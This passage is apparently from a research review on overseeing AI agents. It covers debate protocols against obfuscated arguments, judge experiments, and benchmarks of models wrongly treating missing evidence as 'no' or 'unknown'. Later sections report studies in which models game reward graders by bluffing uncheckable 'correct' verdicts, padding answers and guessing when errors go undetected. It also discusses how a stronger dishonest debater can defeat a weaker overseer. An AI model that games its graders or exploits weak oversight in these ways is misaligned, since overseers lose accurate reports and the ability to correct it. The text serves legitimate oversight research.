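3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim. The prover gains if it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom level, a human judge decides the chosen subclaim directly.

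Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.5. A prover gains 0.4 if it called the estimate too high and loses 0.4 if it called it too low. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator can't gain by giving dishonest estimates early and honest ones at the end.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one is false and give each a 0.99 probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. The prover carries the burden of proof, so it loses if neither side can locate the flaw.

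### How delicate can an argument be?

The protocol protects honest provers only if their arguments are stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a set of answers that may contain mistakes, and M the rule that turns answers into a conclusion. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer in z′ has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

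P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε

This has to hold for every ε above 0, however the mistakes are related. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that more than half do. To overturn it, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong. If somebody picks those 15 at random, each of the 60 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has 100 steps and needs all of them, one wrong step overturns it. Picking that step at random gives each a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

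The original definition contained an error that undermined the main theorem. It used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong. These probabilities can differ greatly when mistakes are linked. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong, each has a 1/100 chance of being wrong, but once 99 are known to be right, the last must be wrong. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error.

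The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims and V the prover's payoff. Completeness means that an honest prover can succeed. If the prover knows the correct answers and has a ρ-stable argument, then whatever the estimator does,

average V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

If each of these two conditions fails on at most a share γ of the questions, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions.

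Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every prover there is an estimator, with computing needs comparable to the prover's, such that over all questions

average V ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is an error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. When ρ = 4 and d = 1, an honest prover can get at least 0.0625, while a prover that answers 60% of questions correctly gets at most 0.0375 + η.

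Completeness, unlike soundness, requires a stable argument, so the protocol can reject true claims. Suppose again that ρ = 4 and d = 1, and that the estimator labels the claim false from the start. To stay consistent, it has to give the subclaims probabilities under which the claim fails.

| The prover's argument | The claim | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support it, and more than half are needed | True | At least 0.25 |
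| All 100 steps are needed, and all are correct | True | 0.01 |
| All 100 steps are needed, and one unknown step is wrong | False | 0 |

With the studies, the estimator has to underrate at least one of the 60 by 0.25 or more, and the prover can point to it. With the 100 correct steps, the estimator only has to underrate each by 0.01. A prover that correctly judges every step to be right still gets a payoff far below 0.0625, almost the same as for the false claim. A judge that accepted this argument would have to accept obfuscated ones too.

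Setting ρ to 100 would allow the correct argument, but it would lower the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 0.0001, and training would have to be sensitive to differences that small. The prover also can't use many subclaims at each level, because going from 5 to 10 multiplies the upper bound on the compute the estimator needs by about 65,000.

A prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, however many unstable ones exist. For the coding agent's algorithm, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the prover supply many tests that together make correctness likely, even if each is open to doubt. But tests on a sample of inputs can't establish that an algorithm is correct on every input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that future debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest, which seems a better way to settle claim (c).

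### Does this solve the problem?

Commenting on the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Barnes also found the paper's title, which implies that the method avoids obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version still has the same title.

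Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He thought many people had worried about false claims getting through, which the protocol prevents. Barnes answered that the problem had always been completeness. Anyone can keep out false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the long, delicate arguments that are correct.

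Barnes seems right about this, since the protocol rejects the correct argument in the table. But it can still accept a long argument that rests on plenty of independent evidence. Nobody knows how many true claims have such arguments. Barnes suspected that honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent evidence.

The guarantee also assumes that the two systems have similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows, and that the result won't hold if the prover is a much stronger model. Overseers most need the guarantee when checking a much stronger new model, but they would lose it if they used an older, trusted model as the estimator.

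### Running the debate many times

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to deal with delicate arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with those that matter more to the conclusion more likely to be picked. The debate continues in the same way on that subclaim, until a human judges the last one.

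The opponent doesn't need to know where the mistake is. If the prover's claim about the 90 studies is false, at least 15 of the 60 it lists as favourable are not, so a random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of hitting one. Over d levels, a debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least

1/ρ^d

With ρ at 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so a prover surviving one debate is weak evidence that its claim is true. Running 191 debates would catch a false claim about 95% of the time. If ρ were 100, the same confidence would take about three million debates.

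Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgements if it can only ask people questions and see their answers. Delicate arguments therefore require many human judgements under any such protocol, not just under one set of rules.

The calculation assumes that the human judge is always right about the last subclaim. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest prover would lose about 2 of the 191 debates and have an 85% chance of losing at least one. A prover with a false claim would lose about 5. An overseer that rejected a claim after one loss would therefore reject most true claims. To tell true claims from false ones, it would have to count losses and run many more debates.

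### Debates with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Across their experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, both before and after a debate. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. When people heard from only one AI adviser, which could be arguing for either statement, accuracy didn't improve.

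This is encouraging, but 42% of the judges still chose the false statement after the debate. They had to pick one of the two statements, although they could report low confidence. Highly confident judgements were more reliable, so an overseer that can suspend judgement could act on those and investigate the others.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Before the debate, both were right far more often than people, so they had less room to improve.

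In a small experiment posted online in 2026, letting the judge check facts made matters worse. The experimenter had a model invent three fictional worlds and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, were given a text about the worlds and debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was either the same model or one with 8 billion parameters. It wasn't given the text, but it could query another model to check whether the text supported a statement, and that model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

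| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side beat the 70B judge | Dishonest side beat the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Two fact checks raised the larger judge's mistakes from 6 to 30 out of 318 debates. The experimenter examined debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact checks but wrongly with them. The smaller judge usually erred because it checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side and then trusted that side more.

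For the larger judge, about 60% of these reversals happened because the fact-checker denied something true, or nearly true, that the honest side had said. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The right answer was "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered "no", which is over-closure. The judge then treated the "no" as evidence against the honest debater.

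The experimenter thought this might be a fault in the fact-checker's design and not in debate itself, and noted that the larger judge was much less likely to be misled by irrelevant truths. The models were weak by the standards of 2026, and the dishonest side tried only one strategy, arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as it could. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could make 20 fact checks, but the experimenter ran only 39 such debates. If its true error rate were still 5.3%, it would have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 right.

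## Can language models tell when missing evidence justifies a "no"?

In one of the debate experiments, a fact-checking model answered "no" about a detail that the text never mentioned. Several studies from 2026 measured how often language models make this mistake, called over-closure, and the opposite one, under-closure. Models make both, and which is more common seems to depend on how they learn whether the source is complete.

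### Same question, same facts, different source

Min and colleagues built a benchmark called CROWN-QA around 2,500 pairs of test items. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which never support a "yes", but they describe the source of the facts differently. In one pair, the model sees three paper titles from a fictional conference and has to say whether the conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. None of the three titles contains that phrase. The right answer is "no" if the titles come from the master index of the proceedings and "unknown" if they come from a highlights digest.

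In half of the pairs, the weaker source is incomplete, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but its scope is too narrow, like an index of the main track when the question covers every track.

The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" items that a model answers with "no", and the under-closure rate is the share of "no" items that it answers with "unknown". These are the results for a plain prompt that didn't explain when a missing fact justifies a "no":

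| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% |

The last column is the hardest to score well on by accident. A model that answers "no" to everything gets half the items right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get about a quarter of the pairs right, slightly more than Gemma did.

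All three models concluded "no" without enough evidence more often than they failed to conclude "no" when the evidence justified it. An unjustified "no" is the dangerous error for the coding agent's claim (b), that no other service calls the function, because it lets the deletion go ahead after only a partial search.

The models did better when the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, getting between 68% and 80% of the pairs right. Other instructions mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. With the rule explained, Qwen over-closed on 27% of items and under-closed on 13%. Asking it to review its answer changed these rates to 9% and 42%. On 100 items of each type, that means 18 fewer wrong "no"s and 29 more wrong "unknown"s, which is worthwhile only if a wrong "no" does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong "unknown". The same instruction made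 Gemma over-close more.

### "Master index" and "highlights digest"

Some of the descriptions state whether the source is complete, and others only imply it by naming a type of source. With the rule explained, Claude Haiku got 98% of the pairs right when one description said the source was complete and the other said it was partial, but 11% when only the type of source implied this.

Nearly all of the errors came from the incomplete sources. Across the four main prompts, the models answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the complete sources, which had names like "master index" or "system of record", but for at most 28% of the incomplete ones, which had names like "highlights digest", "activity feed" or "briefing summary". The review instruction raised Qwen's accuracy on incomplete sources to 58% but lowered its accuracy on complete sources to 54%, so it did little better than guessing.

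These items are a bit unfair. A master index described as listing three titles could also list others, so a careful reader might answer "unknown" to both versions. But the models erred in the other direction, usually by answering "no" to both.

Min and colleagues also used real conference proceedings and drug labels. For a question about two collections of papers, the model received every title from both collections, every title from just one, or a selection of titles from both. With one of the prompts, Claude Haiku correctly answered "unknown" every time it received only one collection, but only 12% of the time when it received a selection from both. Gemma's figures were 99% and 2%, and Qwen's were 100% and 92%. Haiku and Gemma therefore usually detected that a whole collection was missing, but rarely that titles were missing from both. With the same prompt, Haiku answered correctly 96%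 of the time when a drug label's summary stated that it left information out.

### Where the judgement goes wrong

That prompt asked the model to fill in a certificate with three fields instead of answering directly:

- the query scope, which is everything the question covers
- the evidence scope, which is what the source covers and whether it does so completely
- the judgement, true or false, of whether the evidence completely covers the question.

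Suppose change 104 belongs to the Search team, and the overseer finds no approval for it in a register that is complete only for Payments. The certificate should give the query scope as approvals for a Search change, the evidence scope as all Payments approvals, and the judgement as false. A program then turns "false" into "unknown".

For each wrong certificate, Min and colleagues looked for the first field that contained a mistake.

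| Model | Wrong certificates out of 5,000 | Query scope | Evidence scope | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 858 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 606 | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,438 | 27% | 72% | 1% |

The most common first mistake was misdescribing the source. Gemma almost never drew the wrong conclusion from two correct descriptions. These figures are somewhat uncertain because a script compared the models' wording with the right answers and may have misread some of it. A certificate also records what a model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its judgement, as Claude's account of its addition did.

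### When the prompt declares what is complete

Each ClosureBench prompt states what information is complete, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Belardinelli and colleagues presented each of 320 small scenarios, like the one about Service F, under the open-world rule, the closed-world rule and local closure, for a total of 960 questions.

In 128 of the scenarios, the facts determine the answer whichever rule applies. These easy cases raise every model's score. A program that ignored the rule and always treated missing facts as unknown would get 70% of the questions right. A second score therefore covers only the other 192 scenarios and counts one as correct only if the model answers it correctly under all three rules.

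| Model | All questions | Scenarios where the rule matters | "False" justified by local closure | Asked when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 46% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 0% |

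In the first column of results, Mistral Medium made about 42 mistakes in 960 questions, about 41 of them on the 96 questions where local closure justified "false". It often answered those questions with "unknown".

Local closure may be hard because a model has to distinguish missing facts that count as false from missing facts that are unknown. Suppose the record is complete about which services may go into production, but not about which have approval. Nothing in it states or implies that Service F may go into production, so the claim that it may is false. A model that notices that F's approval is unknown could easily conclude that its permission is unknown too.

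The last column comes from the version in which the model had to turn its verdict into an action. Five of the six models asked for information in 21% to 46% of the cases where they should have denied the request. An overseer that did this would repeatedly ask the security team about changes that a complete register already shows are unapproved. Each message is a small burden, but if most of them are pointless, the team may stop reading them carefully.

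Two more versions of the test were closer to an overseer's daily work. In one, the model had a complete source and a partial one. Mistral Medium never treated the partial source as complete, but it treated the complete one as partial 29% of the time. DeepSeek Flash treated the partial source as complete 30% of the time and the complete one as partial 5% of the time, even though in the basic test it had never treated a kind of fact as closed when the prompt left it open. A model's tendency in one format evidently doesn't reliably predict its tendency in another.

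In the other version, the prompt first declared everything complete, and later in the conversation only some kinds of fact. In half of the conversations, these still included the kind in question, so the right answer stayed "false", but five of the six models went back to "unknown" in some of those conversations, from 4% of them for DeepSeek Pro to 97% for Llama 4 Scout. In a company, if somebody announced that the list of objections was no longer complete, an overseer making this mistake could wrongly stop trusting the register of approvals as well.

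### Why the two tests point in opposite directions

Models mostly answered "no" too readily in CROWN-QA and "unknown" too readily in ClosureBench, probably because CROWN-QA requires them to infer completeness from a description, while ClosureBench declares it. Models tend to treat a tidy list with an official-sounding name as complete. When a prompt instead declares that missing facts are false for some kinds of fact but not others, the model has to deny a claim that the prompt never explicitly denies, and "unknown" may seem safer.

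Claude Haiku's results support the first half of this explanation. Under the same prompt, it was right on 98% of pairs when completeness was stated and 11% when it was implied. The second half is more speculative because no model was tested on both benchmarks, and ClosureBench allowed three answers while CROWN-QA allowed two. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the models or the answer format. Running the same models on the same records, with completeness stated in one version and implied in the other, would settle the question.

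In either case, an overseer can't correct the problem by telling its model to be stricter or more cautious in general, because the right correction depends on how the model learned about the source.

### Claims that are mostly supported

A model can also make mistakes when it has the evidence it needs. Liu and colleagues wrote false claims in which the most prominent part is supported and the error is in a less obvious part. One claim about a breast cancer trial gets the type of cancer and the minimum tumour size right, but says that women of any ethnic background can enrol, when the trial accepts only Japanese women. The researchers wrote about 200 such claims for each of three sources (clinical trials, scientific tables and charts) and compared them with ordinary false claims, which might contain a wrong number or a reversed trend.

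For all three sources, all eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of the new claims than of the ordinary ones. On charts, the rejection rate fell from 87% to 61% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, from 95% to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 93% to 88% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers then told Gemini to use a closed-world rule, which they define as rejecting a claim unless the evidence supports every part of it. In another version, they also told it to split the claim into parts first. Gemini rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. Its results under the various prompts lay along a single trade-off curve, and so did Claude Sonnet's ordinary results.

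The chart results show such a trade-off. Given 100 true claims and 100 of the new false ones, Gemini with its ordinary prompt would accept about 39 of the false claims and reject about 24 of the true ones. Claude Sonnet would accept only 17 of the false claims but reject 47 of the true ones, so the two models would make almost the same number of mistakes.

In the chart results, GPT-5-mini accepted more of the true claims than Gemini did and rejected more of the false ones, so some models are better than others at telling the two apart. This suggests that Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that model families differ in how strict they are and not in how well they reason. A single author checked all of the new claims.

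Another of their experiments helps explain the failure. Telling the models how the facts bearing on a claim fit together consistently helped, but just listing those facts did not. Questions about missing evidence also depend on how facts fit together. A model could correctly confirm that the register is complete for Payments and that change 104 is not in it, yet wrongly conclude that nobody approved change 104. That doesn't follow, because 104 is a Search change and the register is only known to be complete for Payments.

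### Noticing that something is missing

In CROWN-QA and ClosureBench, the question names the fact to look for. An overseer often has to notice a gap without such help, for instance when an agent's report on 20 services covers only 19.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this in *AbsenceBench* by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. Scores combined the share of deleted lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. A short program could do the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 70 out of 100, and only 40 on changes to software. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, all three models tested scored at least 86.

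Their explanation is that these models relate parts of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention, and a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. In support of this, marking each gap with "missing line" raised Claude's score on software changes from 36 to 65 when it wasn't using extended reasoning. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

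*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in a more realistic setting, though. It tested AI judges that compare a doctor's notes with a transcript of the consultation, using accurate notes and flawed copies of them. Some copies had a fact removed, and others had something added or altered. A judge guessing at random would score the flawed copy below the original half of the time. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

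Telling the judges to look for omissions made them flag more notes, including good ones. Repeated voting and automatic prompt improvement didn't produce a usable detector either. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the notes for each one did help. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. This is progress, but both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

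*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives a general reason why omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries. A wrong entry is on the page for a reviewer to question, but the reviewer has to think of a missing one first. Even a reviewer that perfectly judges every item it can name will overlook the items it never names. Asking a model to suggest missing items doesn't reliably fix this, because one large model added more than five wrong items per list.

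The overseer can avoid this by getting the list from another source. If the company keeps an inventory of its services, the overseer can check whether the report covers each of the 20. The overseer then no longer depends on a model to notice the one the agent left out.

### What stronger models might fix

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. CROWN-QA used three small or inexpensive models, and ClosureBench used six mostly mid-sized ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested only in the test of mostly supported claims. ClosureBench and the main part of CROWN-QA also consist of short, templated items, which are much tidier than a company's records. Readers therefore can't use the percentages to predict how often a current model would make these mistakes at work.

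Some of the mistakes will probably become rare. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, already follows ClosureBench's declared rules almost perfectly, so language models can do this task. A stronger model should also easily learn that a highlights digest leaves things out.

But sometimes the text doesn't contain the answer. An approval register, for example, doesn't show that the Search team often approves changes by email. Even a very capable model that reads only the register can only guess whether the register is complete, because that depends on what people in the company do.

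### What the overseer should look up

The overseer should therefore take the evidence scope from metadata (information stored about the source) rather than ask the model to infer it. The metadata could be a completeness statement from the head of security, with separate fields for the kind of fact, the team and the dates. If a source has no such statement, the overseer should treat it as incomplete, even if its name suggests otherwise. Without this rule, a coding agent could call its partial search a "definitive index of callers", and the CROWN-QA results suggest that many models would treat the search as complete.

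Adding the statement to the model's prompt isn't enough. Most of the models in ClosureBench were given such a statement and still often answered "unknown". It would be safer for an ordinary program to compare the scope of the question with the scope of the source and return "no" or "unknown". The model would only have to work out what the question covers, for example that "has anyone signed off on 104?" is about security approval for a Search change. Even for this step, the program could look up which team owns the change.

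The certificates give a rough idea of how much this could help. Claude Haiku got 606 of 5,000 wrong, or 12%. If it no longer handled the evidence scope and the final comparison, only the certificates with a misread question would still be wrong, about 145, or 3%. Gemma's error rate would fall from 29% to about 8%. The real rates might be somewhat higher, because a model that misreads a question can still be right by luck, and some of those lucky answers would become wrong. Min and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

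A company could test its overseer on its own records with the same paired design. It could take 100 questions about approvals that the register doesn't list and ask the overseer each one twice, first stating that the register is complete for the team in question, then that it may have gaps. The overseer passes a question only if it answers "no" the first time and "unknown" the second.

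## What does a model learn when unsupported claims are marked wrong?

A company can also use its overseer's verdicts to train the coding agent. In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. How the grader scores unsettled claims therefore affects which claims the agent later makes.

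### Splitting an answer into claims

Automated factuality graders check long answers one claim at a time. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and enjoyed cycling. The grader splits this into three claims, searches for evidence on each, and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence confirms the place and year of birth but doesn't mention cycling, which Curie did enjoy, the grader needs a rule for the third claim.

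FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, has a third label for such cases, "not enough info". *Veri-R1* (2025) uses the same three labels to train a fact-checking model. FActScore (2023) grades biographies against Wikipedia with only two labels, so it would count the cycling claim as an error and score the answer two out of three. SAFE (2024) searches Google, which covers far more subjects than Wikipedia, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) grades only claims that evidence could verify.

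VeriScore also searches the web, but it counts a true claim as an error if the search finds no support for it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had graded. Where the two people agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were graded correctly, but only 65% of those it rejected were. The choice of source also matters. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims in long answers fell by about 20 percentage points.

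### One set of articles, two scores

For *LLMpedia*, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample. Its prompt forbade it to treat a lack of evidence as refutation. A program also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the model's explanation was that the evidence didn't mention the point. This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

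On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. A grader that counts unsupported claims as errors would therefore score the articles at about 68%, while one that excludes claims with insufficient evidence would score the articles at about 97%.

The researchers conclude that the gap comes from omissions in Wikipedia rather than false claims. The supported share fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure, while the refuted share never rose above 2%. But Wikipedia is also less likely to contradict a false claim about an obscure subject. It neither supported nor refuted 43% of the claims about the most obscure subjects, and the refuted share would be just as low if the model had invented all of that 43%.

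### What each rule rewards

Suppose a grader gives one point for a supported claim and takes one away for an error. It can count unsupported claims as errors or ignore them.

| The model's claim | Unsupported counts as an error | Unsupported is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the evidence supports it | +1 | +1 |
| True, but the evidence doesn't mention it | −1 | 0 |
| False, and the evidence contradicts it | −1 | −1 |
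| False, but the evidence doesn't mention it | −1 | 0 |
| No claim | 0 | 0 |

If unsupported claims count as errors, the model loses points for true claims that nobody has recorded. Suppose it gains one point for a supported claim and loses one for an unsupported claim. If it is 90% sure of a claim, and the evidence covers half of the true claims of that kind, the claim has a 45% chance of being supported, so making it loses 0.1 points on average. The model scores better by leaving it out and keeping to what is well documented. Knowledge-base developers make the same assumption when they treat unrecorded facts as false, but here it changes what the model says.

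If the grader ignores unsupported claims, the model will probably lose a point for inventing a fact about a famous person but not for inventing one about an obscure person. Under the scoring in the table, inventing a fact still earns no more than staying silent. But it does earn more if the reward also favors detail, or if the score is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. An answer with eight supported claims and two contradicted ones would score 80% on that measure, and adding ten invented claims that nobody can check would raise it to 90%.

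### Do answers shrink?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for precision, the share of its claims that are supported, taught it to give much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact is easier to produce than an answer with 50, and both have perfect precision.

In the detailed results, however, training on the precision reward alone led Llama 3.1 8B to make more supported claims per answer (30.0, up from 23.5) and fewer unsupported ones (10.1, down from 22.1). The reward formula probably explains this. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, and an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all of them are.

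The answers kept their length but became less relevant. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers added a reward for beating the original model's answer, the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, and precision fell by less than two points.

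Amatya and colleagues retrained one base model with five published methods for improving factuality. One of them, FAITH, cut the number of supported claims in biographies from 12 to an average of 0.4, yet had the highest precision of the five. The drop came from training on very short reference answers, not from a factuality grader, but it shows that an answer with almost no content can score higher on precision than a fuller one.

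They also criticise the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* because it gives credit for true but irrelevant padding. They found padding in 36% of the biographies from their version of the model trained with it, but the other methods that produced long answers had padding in up to 46% of biographies. Although the reward does credit padding, these results don't show that it caused any.

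### Do models move to claims that nobody can check?

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that doesn't penalize missing support. An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Unsupported claims became much rarer in biographies, the opposite of what we would expect if models exploited the reward by making claims that nobody can check. The total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

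The design may have prevented the problem. The model loses the whole reward for a single contradiction, so every extra claim is a risk. The researchers also dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so the model had little practice on subjects where its false claims couldn't be caught. They also penalised it for drifting too far from the original model, and when they weakened that penalty, the answers became uselessly short. In another version, they rewarded the model for the share of its claims that the documents didn't contradict, and it produced true but less relevant statements.

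Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a reward that gives credit for a verdict that cannot be confirmed. Their models judged whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it could answer "correct". Tests can refute a "correct" answer but never prove it, which makes it much like the coding agent's claim (c) that its algorithm is correct on every input.

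The reward paid b for every "correct", whether true or not, and r for a confirmed failing input. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the failing input works. If that happens with probability p, bluffing pays better whenever

b > pr

One of the coding models found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If answering "correct" earns 1 point, a confirmed failing input has to earn at least 1.36 points for the model to score as well on average by being honest.

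The researchers ran this test on two coding models and four versions of a logic task. When honesty scored higher than bluffing on average, no model ended up bluffing almost all the time. When honesty scored clearly lower, most models did. When it scored only slightly lower, some models recovered because practice made their honest attempts succeed more often.

The models that collapsed into bluffing on one version of the logic task could still tell the cases apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked a random pair of cases, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

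Giving a much larger reward for "buggy" didn't solve the problem either. When an honest attempt earned three times as much reward as a bluff on average, the share of correct functions recognised as correct still fell during training, from 80% to 45% for one coding model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

This is good evidence that models will bluff if a grader rewards claims it can't check. It is weaker evidence about how models behave when a grader gives such claims zero points, because Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded bluffing.

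### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also respond to missing evidence by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can never lower the score. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

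"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring 0. A model with probability p of being right then gains on average by answering exactly when p is greater than t. As with a court's standard of proof, the threshold depends on how heavily each kind of mistake counts. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 0.9.

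Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, but using it in training can go wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that got about 70% of school maths problems right. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems, although it had probably been more than 90% sure of many of them.

*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with a penalty of only 1. Training compares several answers to the same question. Early on, the comparisons that teach the model when to abstain mostly contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". Abstaining therefore scores highest, and the model stops trying to answer before it has learned how. Training one model to follow every confidence target is also difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026),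 an earlier attempt failed, and its researchers blamed the noise from mixing so many targets.

### Errors that the grader misses

The penalty also requires somebody to know which answers are wrong. Suppose the grader catches a share k of wrong answers and marks the rest as right. The average score for answering is then 1 − (1 − p)k/(1 − t), so the model gains by answering if

p > 1 − (1 − t)/k

With a target of 0.75 and a grader that catches every error, the model learns to answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the grader catches half of the errors, the threshold falls to 50%. If it catches a quarter, any guess scores better on average than not answering, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues note that four of the ten tests use language-model graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

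Raising the penalty works only if the grader catches errors equally often on every subject. If it catches a quarter of errors on every subject, a penalty of 15 would restore the 75% threshold. But suppose it catches 90% of errors about famous people and 5% of errors about obscure ones. To maximize its score under the same penalty, the model should answer questions about famous people only when it is at least 93% sure, and should always guess about obscure ones.

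A grader that counts unsupported claims as errors can teach a model to withhold claims it knows are true. If the evidence covers only 70% of true claims, a claim the model knows to be true has a 70% chance of being marked right. With a target of 0.75, the model should make only claims that have at least a 75% chance of being marked right, so it should always leave this one out.

### What should an unsettled claim cost?

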